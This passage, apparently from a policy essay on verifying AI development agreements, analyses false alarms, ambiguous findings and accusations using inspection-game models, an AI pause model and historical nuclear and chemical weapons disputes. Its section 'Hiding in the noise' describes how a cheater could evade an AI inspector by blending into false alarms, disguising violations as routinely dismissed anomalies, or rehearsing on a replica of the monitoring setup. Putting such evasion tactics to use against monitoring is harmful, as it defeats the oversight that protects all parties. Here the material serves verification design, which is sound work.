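Arms control theorists reached a similar condition by treating inspection as a game, in which each side chooses its best strategy given what the other is likely to do. Avenhaus and Canty, in *Compliance Quantified*, apply this approach to agreements on arms and the environment. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a version with false alarms that differs from the inequality above in two ways. A cheat keeps the gain only if the inspector misses the violation, and a false alarm costs the inspected party some smaller amount *F*, because the inspector eventually clears it up. Complying pays if

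*dL* − (1 − *d*)*G* > *aF*

If the parties can resolve a false alarm with a tenth of the burden of a real violation, the false alarm does less than a tenth as much damage to deterrence as a missed violation. Clearing false alarms quickly and discreetly therefore helps deterrence considerably.

False alarms also weaken the inspector's incentive to inspect. If State B always complied, inspections would produce nothing but false alarms, which take up the inspector's time and erode goodwill. The inspector would rather stop inspecting, which would give State B a reason to cheat. In Avenhaus's solution, State B cheats some of the time, and more often as false alarms increase. Suppose catching a violation benefits the inspector ten times as much as a false alarm harms it, and it detects half of all violations. State B then cheats with a probability of about 1 per cent if the false alarm rate is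 5 per cent, rising to about 5 per cent if the rate is 25 per cent.

As a remedy, Avenhaus proposes that the inspector publicly commit to inspecting every time, at a false alarm rate it announces in advance. If State B believes the announcement, it complies. The best rate to announce is the lowest one at which State B does better by complying than by violating. This rate is above zero, because an inspector that never raised a false alarm would have to set its threshold so high that it missed every violation.

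In the IAEA's shortfall test, cutting the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to one in 1,000 lowered the detection rate from 95 per cent to 58 per cent, and cutting it to one in 100,000 lowered detection to 16 per cent. If each alarm led directly to a penalty, the penalty needed to outweigh a gain of 30 would be 33 at the 5 per cent false alarm rate, 52 at one in 1,000 and more than 180 at one in 100,000. Reducing false alarms only by making the detector less sensitive can therefore weaken deterrence.

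Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, model two surprise visits a year to a nuclear plant and find that false alarms raise the penalty needed to deter violations. If the detection rate is 50 per cent and the expected false alarm cost per visit is a tenth of the gain from a year's undetected violation, their formula gives a required penalty of 62.5 per cent of that gain, compared with 50 per cent without false alarms. They suppose the real cost is much smaller, however, and conclude that planners may ignore the effect.

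That may be right for nuclear plants, which inspectors rarely visit and where they can usually find out what caused an alarm. In both models, inspectors clear up every false alarm. An AI inspector examines far more items, and its reviewers may never find out whether three odd files came from a fault or a breach. A false alarm that nobody can clear up may leave State B almost as badly off as a real violation would.

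### Cooperation that sometimes punishes the innocent

So far State B has made a single choice. Over a long agreement, each side can also respond to what it thinks the other did last month. Edward Green and Robert Porter analyzed how noise affects such arrangements in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). They considered a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm sees only the market price, not what the others produce, and the price falls if somebody cheats but also if demand is weak. If the firms overlooked every low price, each could secretly sell more and blame demand. They therefore start a price war of fixed length whenever the price drops below a trigger level.

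In equilibrium no firm cheats, and all the firms know it, so every price war punishes firms that kept the agreement. The firms still fight price wars because members would have a reason to cheat if low prices went unpunished.

In an AI agreement, the equivalent of a price war might be a temporary suspension of the limits. Suppose that each month of cooperation is worth 1 to each side and a month of racing is worth 0, and that each side values next month at 99 per cent of this one (a discount factor *δ* of 0.99). A warning sign sets off a suspension of *T* months. It appears with probability *a* in a month when State B complies and *d* in a month when it cheats. The value of the agreement to a compliant State B is then

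*V* = 1 / (1 − *δ* + *aδ*(1 − *δ*^*T*))

The penalty is the cooperation that State B loses during the suspension, so *L* = *δ*(1 − *δ*^*T*)*V*. False alarms do damage twice here. They narrow the difference between *d* and *a*, and by making the agreement less valuable they also leave State B with less to lose. With a 5 per cent monthly chance of a false warning and a 30 per cent chance of a correct one, the length of the suspension has these effects:

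| Length of suspension | Largest gain from a month's cheating that the threat outweighs | Value of the agreement, compared with one free of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 months of cooperation | 78% |
| 12 months | 1.8 | 64% |
| 24 months | 2.6 | 49% |
| Permanent | 4.2 | 17% |

The last column shows why forgiveness is worthwhile, since two honest parties that end their agreement for good at the first warning lose most of what it was worth to them. But forgiveness also weakens deterrence, as the middle column shows. A six-month suspension will not stop anyone who stands to gain more than about a month's worth of cooperation. Other lenient rules, such as graduated penalties, involve a similar trade-off. More accurate warnings partly avoid it. If the false alarm rate fell to 1 per cent, a 12-month suspension would deter violations that gain up to 2.9 months' worth of cooperation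 and would preserve 90 per cent of the agreement's value, which is better on both counts than a 24-month suspension at the higher rate.

All this assumes that cheating can be punished later. A cartel member that cheats in March is still in the market in April, but a state that secretly built a much stronger AI system might gain a lead that no later suspension could take away.

### Gan's model of an AI pause

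*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a single secret breakout can decide the outcome. Two rival powers stop developing more capable AI. The follower is six months behind, and if it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to overtake the leader. The leader would have those 12 months to find out and restart its own programme.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it breaks out undetected. A country that the other side catches in time gets 1.0. Breaking out undetected therefore gains 0.7 over complying, while being caught lowers the payoff from breaking out by 2.2. Gan's condition is the same inequality with no false alarms, so the chance of detection has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent, to deter a breakout.

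Findings arrive at random, at an average of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one in 12 months is 1 − e^(−12*m*). A 32 per cent chance requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Deterrence therefore needs few findings, but a government that broke out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

Monitoring also costs money, and in Gan's example neither country would pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a later breakout would take less time. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. After about 19 months, deterring the follower requires more monitoring than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could still afford enough at month 32, and the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout begun then could succeed. Gan chose the payoffs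 and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

The model includes no false findings, an omission that Gan says could make agreement harder. A rough calculation, which is not Gan's, suggests how much harder. If each country has an average of 0.01 false findings a month, the two together have 0.02. If any false finding ends the pause, the chance that two fully compliant countries complete a 36-month pause is e^(−0.02 × 36), or about 49 per cent.

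A rate of 0.01 a month means about one false finding per country every eight years. If an AI inspector raised a thousand false flags a day in each country, reviewers would have to clear all but about one in three million of them to reach that rate.

False findings also make the pause less attractive to join. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing before monitoring costs. If a pause that ends early is worth no more than a race, the pause's 49 per cent chance of surviving cuts that expected gain to about 0.73, enough to cover monitoring that produces 0.027 findings a month. Deterrence needs 0.032, so neither country would sign. The assumption about early endings is pessimistic, because a pause that ended after two years would still have allowed two years of safety research.

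If the pause ended only after two findings against the same country, its chance of surviving 36 months would rise from 49 to 90 per cent. However, the chance of two findings within a 12-month breakout is only about 6 per cent, and deterrence requires 32 per cent. Reaching 32 per cent would take three times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would accept. If false findings tripled as well, the pause's chance of survival would fall back to 50 per cent. Forgiving the first finding helps much more if that finding triggers an investigation that brings new evidence, instead of a wait for the next random finding.

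### Hiding in the noise

Two readers commenting on the online version of Cankaya's draft described how false alarms could weaken the covert-adversary argument. One predicted that inspector agents would flag so many innocent workloads that a cheating state could persuade the verifying party to disregard the flags. The other argued that a cheat would not need to evade the random samples, because it could "sit inside the noise band" while reviewers learned from repeated false alarms to dismiss anomalies. This reader added that the detector's false alarm rate limits what any later procedure can attribute, whoever runs it.

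The objection exposes a gap in the deterrence argument, which treats a single detection as enough even though a correct flag deters nobody if someone dismisses it.

How much this helps a cheat depends on how reviewers choose which flags to dismiss. Suppose they have time to follow up only one flag in fifty, chosen at random, and the inspector flags 90 per cent of the violations it checks. If follow-up always settles the matter, each checked violation has a 1.8 per cent chance of being exposed. A state with ten violations in the checked sample would face about a 17 per cent risk of exposure, and one with 300 would almost certainly be found out. Random neglect therefore protects only small-scale cheating. The danger is greater if reviewers learn to dismiss a recognisable type of anomaly, such as mislabelled backup copies. State B could then disguise every violation as that type and keep its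 risk near zero however often it cheated.

The noise also can't hide a steady stream of violations for ever. In an earlier example, an inspector raised a thousand false flags and nine correct ones each day. If false flags occur independently, their daily number varies by about 32 either way, so nobody would notice nine more. But after about four and a half months, a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would detect the extra flags 95 per cent of the time. Aumann and Lindell's biased coin can be detected in the same way after enough tosses. The test requires the normal rate of false flags to stay constant. A software update could change that rate, and State B could raise it deliberately beforehand by running odd but permitted workloads.

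A technical design can also limit how much a violator can hide in the noise. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes challenging the inspected party to show that a permitted computation would predict a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for smuggling out the results of undeclared work. This would not expose forbidden uses of a permitted model, because the model's outputs would be perfectly predictable.

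Cankaya's paper points out that deterrence weakens if State B knows it can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but that the agreement collapses if State A treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. It proposes testing the system beforehand to find out what typically causes false alarms, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure and investigation that end in a conclusion of either error or malice.

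The detector's false alarm rate doesn't fix what anyone can find out later. State B has committed itself to the original records, so investigators can demand more of them, rerun the work or look at other evidence. Each step can separate cases that looked identical to the inspector. But investigators have limited time, so the false alarm rate still determines how many flags they can investigate this way.

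Testing is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a list of typical false alarms also gives a violator ready-made excuses. Cankaya accepts that a state could secretly rehearse attacks on a replica of the equipment. State B could use the replica to search for forbidden workloads that set off only the alarms both sides have learned to regard as harmless. To guard against this, reviewers would have to investigate a random share of even the most familiar alarms, and State A would have to plant known violations among them to check that reviewers still catch them. Neither the critics nor Cankaya offers measurements of how reviewers behave after months of false alarms, so it is unknown how quickly they would start to dismiss real violations.

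## Ambiguous findings

After following up a flag, reviewers may still not know what happened, whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate act, or whether the agreement forbids what State B did. In the case of the files labelled as backup copies, it is unclear whether the site carried out a training run and, if it did, whether the wrong label was a software bug or a lie and whether the run was small enough to count as a permitted adjustment. More records might show what the machines did and how the files came to be mislabelled, but they cannot show how small a run must be to count as an adjustment.

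### What happened

Suppose State B has a monitored unit of 300 chips with a 40-minute gap in its records. If State A received hashes for those minutes and State B has lost the originals, State B fails the check under the MIRI design, but reviewers still know that data crossed the cable and when. If the hashes are missing too, the tap may have lost power or somebody may have unplugged it, and there is nothing to recover. Cankaya expects a cheat to avoid leaving hashes missing, because State A would notice that they had stopped. The cheat would instead have to make the tap produce plausible hashes.

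Even without the records, reviewers can calculate the most computing work the gap could hide. In 40 minutes, 300 chips can do at most 200 chip-hours of work. If the agreement capped training runs at 10 million chip-hours, that would be 0.002 per cent of the cap. The same gap across a fleet of 200,000 chips could hide about 133,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 per cent. A single small gap may therefore not be worth a dispute about training, though 40 minutes could be long enough to copy a finished model out of the building.

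### Fault or intent

Cankaya lists three possible causes when a hash doesn't match its record: an attempt at evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a computer's memory, and inspection software that misjudged an unusual case. Inspectors cannot tell these apart from the hash alone, because changing one bit of a file alters its hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole file.

Engineers can sometimes prove the innocent explanation. If the hash covers one megabyte, they can flip each of the 8 million bits in the stored copy and recompute the hash each time. A match would show that the stored copy differs from the original by a single bit. Hashing a gigabyte a second, a machine would finish the search in a little over two hours. If two bits had flipped, however, there would be 32 trillion pairs to try and the same machine would need about a thousand years, so an honest operator could easily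 fail to clear itself this way.

State A may also cause a disagreement deliberately, to leak State B's secrets. In the MIRI design, nothing leaves the secure environment if the clusters disagree, but outsiders can see that they disagreed. State A's cluster could therefore signal one bit of those secrets with each wrong answer. For this reason, Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how many disagreements they will tolerate before becoming suspicious.

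### Whether the rule applies

Suppose the agreement limits a training run to 10²⁶ operations, and State B declares three runs of 4 × 10²⁵ each. Nobody disputes the facts or the intent. Each run uses only 40 per cent of the limit, but the three exceed it by 20 per cent if they are counted as one.

Adding up the computation used in three training runs seems wrong if they trained unrelated models, but counting the runs separately creates a loophole if each continued from the model that the previous one had saved. The right approach is less clear if one model wrote the training data for the next. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects the parties to dispute how to add up a divided run and when better training methods have made a computation limit obsolete. The low thresholds that Seferis and Fist propose would alert inspectors to the pieces but wouldn't settle whether they form one run.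 Negotiators have to define a run in advance or give somebody the authority to interpret the term.

### The attribution problem

It is difficult to tell faults from evasion, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. State A must then choose between weakening deterrence and wrecking the agreement with false accusations. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

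A rough example shows the value of good attribution. Suppose State B has a 40 per cent chance of a serious anomaly in a year if it complies and a 70 per cent chance if it cheats. Punishing every anomaly would punish a compliant state in two years out of five, and cheating would raise the chance of punishment by only 30 percentage points. If State B were instead punished only when a review found that it was cheating, and reviews were right four times in five, the chance of punishment would be 56 per cent for a cheating state and 8 per cent for a compliant one, a difference of 48 points.

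Cankaya proposes escalating disclosure, in which State B reveals more until the parties can tell whether the cause was error or malice, but the steps have not yet been worked out. If a hash check failed, State B might first put neighbouring records and the disk's error log into the secure environment. If those didn't explain the failure, engineers from both states might examine the server and finally interview the staff who ran it.

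The proposal leaves open who decides that a step has failed, how long State B has to respond, and what happens if it refuses to go further. Refusal would look suspicious, but an honest government might also refuse if the server handled military work. The process may also end without an answer. If a disk failed and a technician threw it away, disclosure can't recover the records. The two permitted conclusions also omit some likely explanations, such as a technician deleting logs to save space or a company cheating without its government's knowledge.

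Nuclear inspectors and seismologists have faced the same problem for decades, and three of their cases show what kinds of evidence can resolve it.

### A tremor near Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a nuclear test site. Less than a year earlier, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. According to RFE/RL, CIA analysts first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association quoted a US statement about an event with "explosive characteristics" and a Russian minister's reply that it was "an ordinary earthquake".

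When a tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya in August 1997, the monitoring network's nearest station, in northern Norway, was out of service for repairs. Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues (1997) report in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* that early analysis did not rule out a source on land and found signals like those of an explosion. They collected data from stations outside the network and quickly placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site.

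Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, considered the tremor's location enough to rule out a nuclear test. The water there is about 400 metres deep, and a test would have required a vast drilling operation or left underwater sound or radioactive traces. They also compared the strength of the tremor's compressional and shear waves. The ratio of compressional to shear waves tends to be higher for explosions than for earthquakes, and at a station in Finland it was much lower for the tremor than for earlier Soviet explosions. Ringdal and colleagues considered the ratio inconclusive. They found a smaller tremor from the same place four hours later, which could have been an aftershock, but no others in the following two weeks.

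In November, a panel convened by the CIA's director concluded that the tremor was not a nuclear explosion. Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that the panel could not tell whether it was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion. Russia had been conducting weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August, but the panel thought these were almost certainly unconnected. The panel could rule out a treaty violation without knowing what had caused the tremor.

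Schweitzer and Kennett later reread the records from 23 stations in *Comparison of location procedures* (2002) and found that the source was at least 10 kilometres underground, which ruled out an underwater explosion. They could determine the depth only by including both kinds of wave from the closest station, Amderma in Russia, which the international data centres had not used. Reviewers of an AI dispute might likewise need records from outside the inspection system, such as an electricity company's meter readings, which would help only if somebody had kept them.

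### The Lop Nor dispute, 2020

In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nor, its former test site. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that US officials put the event at magnitude 2.75 and alleged China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. China called the accusation groundless and said Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

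The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026) said that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so the data were not enough to establish their cause with confidence. An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two jolts within seconds of each other, but so can earthquakes. The CTBTO estimated that the events were about 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit a collapse at the site of an explosion, but location estimates for such weak signals are very uncertain.

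A US official nevertheless saw "very little possibility" of anything other than an explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that had also analysed the 1997 tremor, agreed that the ratio of the waves was consistent with an explosion. But it had only a weak signal from one station, and earthquakes can produce a similar ratio there, so it could neither confirm nor refute a test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in pictures of the site either.

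Decoupling also makes the size of any explosion uncertain. According to the US National Academies study that Liang cites, setting off an explosion in a rock cavity reduces its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A signal that looks like 10 tonnes could therefore come from an ordinary 10-tonne explosion or a muffled one of 200 to 400 tonnes. The smaller explosion would help mainly with safety tests and simple low-yield designs, while the larger one could help China improve its warheads.

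More sensitive analysis has not settled the matter. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, reprocessed three days of data from the region by searching for signals that resembled those of known earlier events. The official bulletin listed one event in that time, which Kitov considers too strong to be the alleged test. The new method found 30, including 12 on the disputed day. Most occurred during working hours and probably came from mining and other industry. Analysts have yet to review these automatic detections, and Kitov does not identify any of them as a nuclear test. A more sensitive AI inspector might likewise produce more events that need explaining.

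### Uranium particles in Iran

In 2003, IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared. The particles were certainly there, so the dispute was about their origin. Iran attributed them to contamination on centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. If that was false, Iran might have been enriching uranium to near weapons-grade levels.

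To test the explanation, the agency needed similar parts from the supplier's side. Pakistan, the source of the technology, sent some to Vienna in 2005. That September, the agency's director general reported that the results tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. The agency could not yet account for all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched particles.

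Iran had still broken its obligations. In October 2003, after inspectors had also found particles at a workshop in Tehran, it admitted that it had secretly tested centrifuges there with small amounts of uranium gas. So Iran was probably right about most of the highly enriched particles, but it had also been hiding enrichment work. A procedure that had to attribute the whole finding to either error or malice would have missed one of these facts. An AI inspector's reviewers could face a similar case if State B's logging software really did mislabel files while its engineers used the same site for forbidden work.

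### Is adequate verification a technical question?

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to accept three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell tests from earthquakes, but Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept. If there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a hidden test, three inspections chosen at random would have a 6 per cent chance of including it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. These percentages do not show that either number of inspections would be enough. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

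Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that what counts as adequate verification is always settled politically. Instruments limit what a reasonable person can believe about the chance of evasion, but politicians decide how much risk to tolerate. Some also exploit real uncertainty. Because decoupling was physically possible, opponents of a test ban could assume the most favourable conditions for a cheat and call the ban unverifiable, while supporters could stress how difficult it would be to build the cavity it required. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a secret training run an AI inspector must be able to detect, and how soon. He also describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying restricts inspectors' access, the remaining uncertainty leads critics to demand stricter verification, and stricter verification requires more access.

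The opposing view is that much of the dispute comes from poor instruments and lack of preparation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on AI would be no harder than those negotiators managed in nuclear arms control. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, although weaker earlier ones missed serious violations. That record is encouraging, but it includes only violations that somebody eventually discovered. For example, if China did conduct a nuclear test in 2020, the monitoring network did not identify it.

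Experiments can narrow the range of plausible claims. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). After a similar experiment in 2023, the Arms Control Association (2023) reported that the agency makes seismic data from this work available to researchers around the world. Both sides in a dispute can then compare the disputed signal with records of known explosions. The equivalent for AI would be to run known workloads, both permitted and forbidden, on monitored chips while engineers from both states watched.

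Officials do not always accept what the instruments show. Richards and Kim thought the 1997 tremor showed how well the network could monitor the Russian site, but critics used it to argue that nobody could verify the treaty. Richards and Kim also recall that US researchers found in the 1970s that the government's method of estimating the size of Soviet explosions was biased, and that changing it took more than ten years of argument. In 2026, the test-ban organisation's head argued that the detection limit was a reason for states to bring the treaty into force, so that its other verification tools could be used on small events. A US official said the same limit made the treaty "basically a fig leaf", as GPS Daily's *US says will match alleged Chinese low yield nuclear tests* reports.

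The two views overlap, since Daley also wants joint testing before governments harden their positions, with agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. He cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the test ban's monitoring system, and warns that AI negotiators will not have that long. Better instruments can resolve a case like the 1997 tremor, but every detector has a limit, and governments will still have to decide whether activity too small to detect matters.

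### Yes, no or inconclusive

When evidence runs out, the parties can require a yes or no anyway, let reviewers answer "inconclusive", or ask them for a probability.

A forced answer gives governments a clear basis for acting, but it makes the result depend on who has to prove what. If State B is presumed guilty unless it can explain an anomaly, State A gains by raising anomalies that nobody can explain, and State B is penalized for every lost disk. If State B is presumed innocent unless State A can prove a violation, the best strategy for a cheating State B is to destroy records. The result also depends on the deadline. If the CIA's analysts had been obliged to give a final answer in August 1997, they would have said that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon.

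Reviewers who can answer "inconclusive" do not have to claim more than they know, but the verdict is easy to misuse. State B might seek it by deleting the one log that would incriminate it, then present the result as an acquittal. State A might treat it as a suspicion that State B can never clear. Officials can also use it to avoid stating a conclusion. Richards and Kim complained that US agencies were still calling the 1997 tremor "unresolved" in late September, when seismologists had strong evidence of an earthquake. These abuses would be harder if reviewers had to name the missing evidence and who could supply it. Readers could then tell whether State B was withholding a log it still had or the evidence was unavailable to everyone.

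A probability gives more information than either, but like the chance that a flag is right, it depends on how likely each government thought a violation was beforehand. If the evidence is ten times as likely when State B has broken the rules as when it has complied, an official who put the chance of a violation at 1 per cent should raise it to about 9 per cent, and one who put it at 50 per cent should raise it to about 91 per cent. Reviewers could avoid choosing a starting estimate by reporting only the factor of ten, but that number still depends on which innocent explanations they considered. A training run may be ten times as likely as genuine backups to produce the three files, while a forbidden run may be no more likely to produce them than a permitted adjustment.

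Words such as "probably" leave even more room for interpretation. In 2019, according to Liang, the US State Department wrote that China had "probably" carried out "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. Readers could take that as an accusation or as a statement about activities that the treaty may allow.

State A could also add up weak findings. If it had ten, each 20 per cent likely to be a real violation, it could claim an 89 per cent chance that at least one was real. That would be correct if the findings were independent. If they all had the same cause, so that either all ten were violations or none was, the chance would still be 20 per cent. State B could instead take the findings one at a time and dismiss each as probably innocent.

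## From a finding to an accusation

After reviewers report on State B's three files, State A's government still has to decide what to do. It can accuse State B in public or in private, ask for an explanation without accusing anyone, wait for more evidence, or keep quiet. The United States, for example, did not publicly accuse China over the 2020 event near Lop Nor until more than five years later.

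A government that correctly accuses a rival may get the rival to stop, bring allies to its side and win support at home. If the accusation is wrong, the accuser loses credibility, and the rival can cite the mistake whenever it is accused again. Whether or not the accusation is true, the rival may retaliate, leave the agreement, or work out from the evidence how the accuser learned of the activity and shut off that source.

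Let *p* be the chance that the violation is real, *B* the accuser's gain if it is right, *C* its loss if it is wrong, and *S* the net cost of accusing whatever the truth. Accusing pays if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *S* is above zero, which means

*p* > (*C* + *S*) / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose *B* and *C* are both 10. A government that would lose an intelligence source worth 4 should accuse only if it is more than 70 per cent sure. For a second government that would lose the same source, but whose leader would gain 10 in domestic support from any confrontation with the rival, *S* is −6 and the threshold is 20 per cent. If a finding is 50 per cent likely to be a real violation, only the second government would accuse. Over many disputes, the first would keep quiet about real breaches and the second would accuse innocent states, even if both had the same inspectors and evidence.

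The threshold also depends on whether anyone could expose a mistake. With *S* at zero, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false accusation would come to light only one time in five, the expected loss falls from 10 to 2 and the threshold to 17 per cent. Accusers therefore risk little when they rely on secret evidence.

### Yellow rain, 1981

In the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos told officials in Thailand that aircraft had sprayed their villages with poison, most often a yellow liquid that fell like rain. Many Hmong had fought for the CIA during the Vietnam War, and the communist government of Laos was attacking their last strongholds with Vietnamese help. Fighters in Cambodia made similar claims.

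*The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) recounts how the US government came to blame the Soviet Union. President Carter's administration protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union through diplomatic channels. After all three rejected the charge, it took its evidence to Congress and the United Nations, though it could not yet name the poison. In July 1981, a US military toxicologist suggested trichothecenes, toxins made by moulds that grow on grain, because the reported symptoms seemed to match. A University of Minnesota laboratory then reported finding three of these toxins on leaf and stem fragments from Cambodia. On 13 September, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had "physical evidence". If he was right, the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 convention banning biological and toxin weapons. The following February, US intelligence agencies wrote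 that their evidence of the Soviet role was not scientific proof but that they found the case "thoroughly convincing".

In January 1982, a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials disclosed this in November and said the weapon's makers had added pollen to carry the toxins into victims' lungs. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how outside scientists reached a simpler explanation, that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The pollen came from local plants, no two spots contained the same mixture, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In March 1984, Meselson and two bee specialists were in Thailand when wild honeybees, flying too high to be easily seen, dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over about an acre within minutes. Chinese scientists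 had traced a similar scare in Jiangsu province to bees in 1976.

Other tests also cast doubt on the toxin results. A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in any of 251 samples from alleged attacks, and British, French and Swedish laboratories also found none. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before these tests. Tucker cites a US Navy study in which the toxins disappeared from leaf surfaces in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson respond that the pure toxins are stable and that nobody has shown that they decay under the conditions in which the laboratories stored the samples.

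The public case also relied on the claim that people who had not been attacked tested negative. According to Meselson and Robinson, a 1987 report from the US military's own medical intelligence centre listed positive results for 24 of 146 such people, or 16 per cent. The Minnesota laboratory had reported positives in nearly 40 per cent of about 80 samples from alleged victims. These figures suggest that a positive result was less than two and a half times as likely in an alleged victim as in anyone else, which is weak support for a charge of toxin warfare.

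The interviews had similar faults. In 1979, a US Army team's interpreters selected only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and the questionnaire assumed that the attacks had happened. From 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense departments re-interviewed some of these witnesses, and several now said they had only heard about the attacks from others. One resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, and he had never seen one. In November 1985, the team cabled Washington that the information was "too incomplete or implausible on which to base conclusions". The government never acknowledged this in public, and outside researchers learned of it through freedom of information requests. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the government meanwhile kept repeating the charge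 in its annual reports on Soviet compliance.

Meselson was a leading critic of the charge, so his account is not neutral. Tucker is more cautious and leaves open whether someone used a different chemical. Officials asked why bees would defecate only on rebel villages, but reports would also have clustered wherever Americans were asking for them. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation. The evidence that the yellow spots were bee droppings is strong, and nobody recovered a contaminated shell or rocket despite hundreds of alleged chemical attacks.

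At least fourteen other governments investigated, but only Canada, Britain and France publicly backed the United States, and Australia openly doubted its accusation. Most of the rest kept their results to themselves, which Tucker attributes partly to fear of damaging US-Soviet arms talks. The unpublished results may have included evidence that would have cleared the Soviet Union as well as evidence against it.

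The Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 convention with a huge biological weapons programme, but nobody has found evidence that the programme included trichothecenes. The United States had therefore staked its credibility on a breach that probably never happened, and the scale of the actual programme stayed hidden until defectors revealed it. When American officials said that secret intelligence supported the yellow rain charge, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1986 yearbook advised readers to ignore the claim.

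Tucker thinks Washington had forgotten the lesson by August 1998, when it fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Its public case that the factory made a nerve gas ingredient relied on one soil sample, and no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result.

### The search of the *Yinhe*, 1993

In July 1993, US intelligence agencies reported that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve gas to Iran. John Tkacik, then a senior China analyst at the State Department, remembered the intelligence as "solid gold" in an oral history excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). The CIA worried that if it told China, someone would remove the evidence. American diplomats therefore first asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether exporting such chemicals would be illegal, and named the ship only after it had left Chinese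 ports.

The United States wanted China to call the ship home quietly. But in early August China made the dispute public, denied that the ship carried chemical weapon ingredients and accused the United States of bullying. The United States had no legal right to board the ship at sea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). American warships followed it for weeks while Gulf states refused to let it dock. The two governments finally agreed that Saudi officials would search it at the port of Dammam with American experts present. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens, and the inspectors found no chemical weapon ingredients in any of the ship's 600 or so containers.

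The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. Some officials still believed the chemicals had been aboard and the crew had unloaded or dumped them. One said he did not care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because what counted was showing that the United States would act. In terms of the formula above, he saw a benefit in making the accusation whether or not it was true, and officials who think that way need very little evidence to accuse.

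Nobody outside China has established what went wrong. Tkacik said analysts never worked out whether China had set them up or a container had missed the ship. Di Hua, a Chinese arms control specialist at Stanford University, later said the chemicals had been on an early cargo list but Chinese customs had stopped them. If so, the intelligence was accurate when collected but out of date by the time the United States acted on it.

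China demanded an apology and $13 million. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports that Chinese officials also used the error against a separate American charge, that China had sold missile parts to Pakistan, by describing both in the same words. Tkacik recalled that they kept citing the *Yinhe* whenever Americans raised intelligence about weapons sales. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the episode would make American officials too cautious. A false accusation can thus make later accusations rarer and less credible, even when they are true.

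### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

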